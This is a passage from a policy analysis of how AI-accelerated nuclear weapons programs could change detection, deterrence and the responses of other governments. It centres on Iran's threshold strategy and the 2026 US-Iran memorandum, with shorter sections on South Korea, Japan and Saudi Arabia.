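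The case for acting early is sound, but in the model an upgrade helps most if it is in place before P overtakes D. Allison and Herzog say that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces risk more than doubling its size. That is true of the first ordinary upgrade on the fastest path, although moving it from year 3 to year 1 delays the crossing by only about seven weeks. On the middle path, doubling that upgrade delays the crossing by about six months, while bringing it forward does almost nothing because it already arrives in time.

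They also rank raising the minimum chance of detection among the most effective measures, and write that an increase from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fast-growth cases. Their formula gives a much smaller benefit. The share of programs that escape detection once P is far ahead would fall from 90% to 85%, which would reduce the number of undetected attempts by about 6%.

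## What faster programs would mean for deterring proliferation

Allison and Herzog expect that if AI improves very fast, efforts to reduce states' desire for the bomb will achieve more than better detectors will. Governments try to influence whether a state builds a bomb by threatening it with sanctions, sabotage or attack if it does, and offering it security or trade if it doesn't.

In the 1970s the United States warned South Korea that it would withdraw its protection if the country continued with a weapons program, according to Levite and Dalton. West Germany and Italy explored the bomb more seriously than other NATO members, and both were rewarded with a part in the alliance's nuclear-sharing arrangements. Threats have a mixed record. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union discovered that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site and pressed it to stop. South Africa didn't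 test, but it later built several weapons in secret.

A leader who coldly compared the two options would build a bomb if:

p × V − (1 − p) × C > G

Here p is the chance of finishing before anyone stops the program, V is the value of having a bomb, C is what the state loses if it is stopped, and G is what it gains by refraining. Suppose V and C are both 100 and G is 20. The leader would then need odds of at least 60% to go ahead. Doubling C would raise that threshold to 73%, while tripling G instead would raise it to 80%. A faster program increases p. If AI raised p from 50% to 65%, the original threats and promises would no longer be enough to deter the leader.

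For threats to work, the state must also expect to be safe if it complies. If its leader expects a 50% chance of attack even without building a bomb, a 35% chance of success is enough to make building one the better choice. This is a serious problem with Iran, which Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 even though US intelligence judged that it wasn't building a weapon.

### Latent deterrence

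Latent deterrence relies on the ability to build a bomb rather than on having one. Levite and Dalton cite a remark attributed to Israeli leaders that a bomb "only a screwdriver away" deters nearly as well as one on display.

Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, reviews the debate over latent deterrence in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026), published in the Texas National Security Review. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann describes three ways latent deterrence could work. A state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, threaten to build one and use it, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. Fuhrmann expects this to work if the state can produce fissile material, has a lot at stake, and its program isn't unambiguously for weapons.

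Other scholars are more skeptical. Tristan Volpe argues that a state very close to a bomb can easily make its threats believable but struggles to convince others that it will hold back if they comply. Kenneth Waltz called such capabilities "at best a shaky deterrent". Fuhrmann and a co-author, however, found that states able to build a bomb were less likely to be targeted in disputes, though states with advanced nuclear industries may be harder targets for other reasons.

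### How latent deterrence failed Iran

Iran seemed to meet all three of Fuhrmann's conditions during the regional conflict that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023. Brewer examines what Iran tried to prevent with its threshold status between then and January 2025, and how far it succeeded.

| What Iran wanted to prevent | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Censure by the IAEA's Board | No resolution in November 2023 or March 2024 | Censured in June 2024 |
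| Heavy US retaliation for attacks by allied militias | Limited strikes, after long delays | 85 targets hit on February 2, 2024 |
| Israeli attacks on strategic sites in Iran | None until April 2024 | Air defences and missile production hit in 2024, nuclear sites in June 2025 |

In the early months, Iran's leaders thought the strategy was working. US forces endured 19 attacks in ten days before they first responded. In January 2024 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence without breaking any rules.

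The threats became explicit that April. Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Before Israel responded, the Revolutionary Guards officer responsible for protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that an attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel then struck only air-defence equipment near one site, and Iranian officials may have concluded that the warning worked.

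By October, Israel had crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and Iran was probably in more danger than in April. But Iranian officials now made very few nuclear threats. Brewer infers that they had come to think such threats were more likely to provoke an attack than prevent one. They also doubted that Iran could finish a bomb quickly enough in a crisis, so Iran quietly stepped up research that would help it build one faster. That research became a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

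Brewer suggests several reasons why Israel wasn't deterred. It probably doubted that Iran would carry out its threat, and it trusted its intelligence services to detect a race for the bomb before Iran could finish. Iran's allies, missiles and air defences were also much weaker than in 2023. The Trump administration was willing to approve an attack, whereas President Biden had urged restraint.

Brewer concludes that Iran's threshold status brought it far more risk than benefit. The evidence that deterrence failed is strong, since Israel crossed nearly every line Iranian officials had drawn. It is harder to tell how much the nuclear program contributed to the attack, because Iran moved closer to a bomb while its other defences were collapsing, and either change could have made an attack more tempting. It is equally hard to tell whether threshold status explains the early successes of deterrence,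 because Washington already wanted to avoid a regional war.

One case can't show that latent deterrence always fails. A state with strong conventional forces, or one whose rivals had poor intelligence, might do better. But Iran's experience shows that meeting Fuhrmann's conditions isn't enough, at least if its program still counted as ambiguous. Brewer thinks it did, because neither US nor Israeli intelligence believed that Ali Khamenei had ordered a bomb. Brewer adds, however, that the distinction had come to matter little to the governments deciding whether to attack.

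### An attack that comes too late or too early

Speed was central to Iran's problem, because a threat to build a bomb in response to an attack is more credible if the state can finish before the attacker attacks again. But the work needed to build a bomb that quickly also gives rivals a reason to strike first.

If a secret program takes 12 months and a rival needs two months to prepare and carry out an attack, the rival can wait until month 10 to decide. If the rival is 50% sure at the start that the program is real, and each month of watching adds four percentage points, it will be 90% sure by then.

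If AI cuts the program to nine months, a rival that still waits until it is 90% sure will decide a month after the bomb is finished. To attack in time, it has to decide in month 7, when it is only 78% sure. Its chance of attacking a state that isn't building a bomb then rises from 10% to 22%.

These numbers are invented, but rivals do face this choice and will probably make it differently. Levite and Dalton find that governments facing a threshold state tend to put off a decision, hoping to get better information or to avoid a failure while in office. The United States deliberated inconclusively about China in the 1950s and 1960s and later about North Korea, and both got the bomb. When a state is dangerous to attack, a faster program therefore mostly increases the risk that other governments act too late.

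For Iran, an early attack looks like the greater risk. Israel and the United States have shown that they will bomb its nuclear sites without evidence that it has decided to build a weapon. Israel could wait as long as it did partly because it expected to detect a race for the bomb in time to stop it. The loss of inspections has probably weakened that confidence already, and a shorter program would weaken it further.

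A faster program would give rivals less time to attack Iran. If the risk of attack were 5% a month, a 12-month program would have a 54% chance of finishing and a nine-month program 63%. That advantage would disappear if the acceleration alarmed rivals enough to raise the monthly risk to 6.6%. A state that stays at the threshold without building a bomb would get no advantage but would still face the higher risk every month.

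Breakout timelines are only part of what leads to an attack. Trump and other US officials gave different justifications for the February 2026 strikes, including setting back the nuclear program and preempting a missile attack, according to Fortune (2026). Brewer describes the campaign's aims as toppling Iran's government and destroying its conventional forces. An exact estimate of Iran's time to a bomb might not have prevented the strikes.

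### Believing that AI has made a difference

AI could change what governments do even if it saves a program no time. In the example above, a rival that wrongly believed the program would take nine months would still decide in month 7 on weaker evidence, even though it could have waited until month 10. A leader who overestimated AI's help might start a program with little chance of finishing, and be attacked for it.

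Such beliefs would be hard to correct. Unlike centrifuges, which inspectors can count, the time saved by a model running on a weapons laboratory's own computers cannot be measured. A rival inclined to assume the worst would find little evidence to the contrary. The threatened state might even encourage the belief, as Iranian officials did when they boasted of their capabilities in early 2024, and inadvertently make itself a target.

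This is an inference from how governments have behaved without AI. In 2002 most US intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. In March 2026 Trump spoke of an Iranian bomb within two weeks, while US intelligence estimated nine months to a year. There is no public evidence that beliefs about AI have yet influenced a decision to attack or to build a bomb, and AI isn't among the reasons Brewer gives for Israel's attack.

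Governments can reduce the risk of attacking too early by asking which task AI is supposed to have sped up, by how much, and whether that task was holding the program up. The general claim that AI has made a bomb easier to build is not, alone, a reason to attack sooner.

### What Iran's leaders want

Some Iranian officials regret that Iran stopped at the threshold. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister, he would support building a bomb. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the Israeli research institute INSS, opens with his remark. Levite and Dalton think Iranian leaders could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them exposed, especially when they compare Iran with North Korea.

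The new supreme leader's views are less certain. Soon after Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father in March 2026, US officials were "largely in the dark" about whether he wanted a bomb, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

On July 24, Julian Barnes reported in the New York Times that US intelligence believed Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been (*Iran's New Leader Is More Open to Pursuing a Nuclear Weapon, U.S. Intelligence Says*, as listed in a Carnegie Endowment news digest). According to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), he sees less value in a crude bomb and wants a warhead that could eventually fit on a long-range missile.

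The officials who described this assessment said much of the intelligence dated from before the war. It came from public statements and conversations that, according to the South Korean site inews24, US agencies had intercepted. The war could have changed his mind in either direction. It killed his father, wounded him, and showed that Iran's threshold status hadn't protected the country. It also showed how far Israel and the United States would go. The officials had seen no effort to restart the weapons program, although Iran had moved centrifuges into the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain.

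It is also unclear how much his wishes matter. In May, CNN's sources said that he was helping to shape war strategy but that his authority was uncertain (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). A New York Times investigation, summarized in Startmag's *Who Really Governs Iran?*, describes him as leader in name only, with a group of Revolutionary Guards generals making the main decisions.

If the July assessment is right, Iran's goal is now a missile warhead, which would be more dangerous than a first device but would take two years longer to build, according to the estimate reported in early 2025. Foreign governments can't count on those extra two years, because Iran could still test a crude device first.

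In June, Bloomberg reported that Western officials thought Iran was more likely to pursue a weapon covertly than it had been before the first strikes a year earlier. The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*, which relays the Bloomberg report, attributes the concern mainly to the loss of inspections. It adds that the IAEA's director general believed just over 200 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium was underground at Isfahan, enough for about five bombs.

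This view is compatible with the US estimate that the 2025 strikes lengthened Iran's time to a bomb. Iran may need more time to build a bomb than before and still be more likely to try, since it has more reason to want one and inspectors are less likely to notice. But the officials were judging a risk, and neither the lack of inspections nor a leader's reported wishes show that Iran has started building a weapon.

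### The June memorandum and its collapse

The memorandum that the United States and Iran signed on June 17, 2026, combined most of the promises a government can make to a threshold state. Both sides promised not to start another war, according to Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026). Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Washington offered to waive sanctions and that Iran was, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. The memorandum also provided for a reconstruction package of at least $300 billion.

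Before a round of attacks in early June, the US-Iran talks had narrowed to enrichment limits, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). The Islamabad memorandum left the details of the nuclear limits to a final deal, which the two sides had 60 days to negotiate, so it did nothing by itself to lengthen Iran's time to a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) made this point at the time, but supported the memorandum because it could lead to an agreement that would.

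The US-Iran memorandum of understanding broke down mainly over shipping. The two governments disagreed about who controlled the Strait of Hormuz, Iran attacked ships that didn't use its approved route, and the United States resumed its strikes. *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reposted by Dominican Republic Post, blames the memorandum's vague wording. By mid-July each side was accusing the other of breaking the agreement first, though neither had formally declared it void, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). The memorandum expired on August 17.

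The memorandum collapsed in less than a month, too soon to show much about whether Iran would accept nuclear limits in return for security and trade. The collapse is stronger evidence that a pledge not to attack is hard to keep while the two governments are fighting over something else. It also gave Iran another reason to doubt that restraint would keep it safe, and the United States another reason to doubt Iran's promises.

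By November 21, talks had stalled over the enriched uranium, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that ten days earlier, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had repeated that the uranium would not leave the country. That position doesn't rule out diluting it inside Iran, which is the minimum the June memorandum required.

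### South Korea, Japan and Saudi Arabia

South Korea and Japan have much less reason than Iran to fear U.S. airstrikes if they move toward a bomb, but they have more to lose from a break with the United States, which protects both. For them, the dangerous period would begin when that protection became doubtful and end when they had their own weapon.

A faster program would shorten this period, which could make building a bomb look safer. But it could also make building one less urgent. If South Korea's leaders were confident that they could build a bomb within months of losing American protection, they would have less reason to build one now. AI could shorten South Korea's weapons work without giving them that confidence, because the country has no weapons-usable material. Producing it would require plants that Washington would notice and could oppose.

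Japan already has much of the technology for producing fissile material, so its politics matter more than its technical timeline. Its prime minister faced domestic opposition after announcing in 2025 that the government would reassess its non-nuclear principles. Levite and Dalton suggest that some states avoid even reaching the threshold because the effort might create momentum that politicians couldn't stop. Faster technical work would leave domestic opponents less time to organize.

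Saudi Arabia has tied its decision on nuclear weapons to Iran's. If its leaders believed AI had brought Iran closer to a bomb, they could start preparing earlier, even if Iran had done nothing new. AI would do little to help Saudi Arabia catch up, because the country has no known enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its leaders would probably look for foreign technology or a stronger security guarantee instead.

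Washington would have more influence over an ally than over Iran, but using it could backfire. Threatening to withdraw protection might stop the ally's program, or it might confirm the fear that started it. Levite and Dalton emphasize that if a state is rewarded for stopping, others may approach the threshold to get the same reward.

### Which delay each response protects

Governments have several ways to respond to a faster program, and each one protects a different part of the time before a bomb.

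| Response | What it protects | How AI could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on material | Breakout time | Little, if enrichment is the slowest stage |
| Inspections | Time left after detection | A shorter program makes early detection more valuable |
| Security guarantees | Time before a state decides to build | Little, unless AI makes a bomb look much easier |
| Controls on AI models | Preparation time for weaponization | They aim to prevent the saving itself |
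| Force | Whichever stage the attack damages | A shorter program leaves less time to attack |

The case for **limits on material** is strongest if AI mainly speeds up weaponization, because these limits can keep enrichment the slowest stage. Diluting Iran's 60% uranium and limiting its centrifuges would move Iran back toward that situation. The 2015 deal did something similar, and its main benefit may have been that Iran would have spent most of the year it needed for a bomb on enrichment that inspectors could see. The main weakness of these limits is undeclared material or centrifuges. If a tenth of Iran's 60% uranium were left out of a deal, Iran would have roughly enough for one bomb.

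Inspections can give governments more time to respond by detecting a program earlier, though they don't slow the program itself. Moving from monthly to daily checks can raise an alarm up to 29 days sooner, which would offset AI shortening a program by almost a month. But inspectors need the state's permission, and they have no routine mandate to look for weapons work, where AI may help most. Levite and Dalton also warn that a threshold state can use inspections to document its progress and present it as legitimate.

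**Security guarantees** can keep a state from starting a weapons program, in which case it doesn't matter how fast it could build a bomb. The best examples are the US allies that considered nuclear weapons and gave them up. But guarantees depend on the state believing the promise. Ukraine surrendered the Soviet-era weapons on its territory in 1994 in return for assurances that didn't protect it. Adversaries are even harder to reassure. The closest thing to a guarantee that Iran has been offered, the June pledge not to start a war, failed within a month.

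Controls on AI models would help most against a state that has nuclear material but lacks expertise. An AI company can refuse requests, and it may notice suspicious work and report it. The main weakness is that a state can run an open-weight model privately, so blocking access to the strongest closed models would probably delay the state's access to AI help by some months rather than prevent it. Companies also can't easily distinguish weapons work from ordinary engineering.

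Military force can add time when a state is already close to a bomb, as the June 2025 attacks did. Brewer thinks the threat of detection and attack had earlier made Iran hesitate to race for a weapon. But the June attacks also ended the inspections that would have given warning if Iran moved its uranium, and the first two months of war in 2026 did not lengthen the US estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Iran, now fighting for its government's survival, attacked Gulf energy sites and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Each further attack on Iran could do more harm and gain less time, while giving its leaders another reason to want a bomb.
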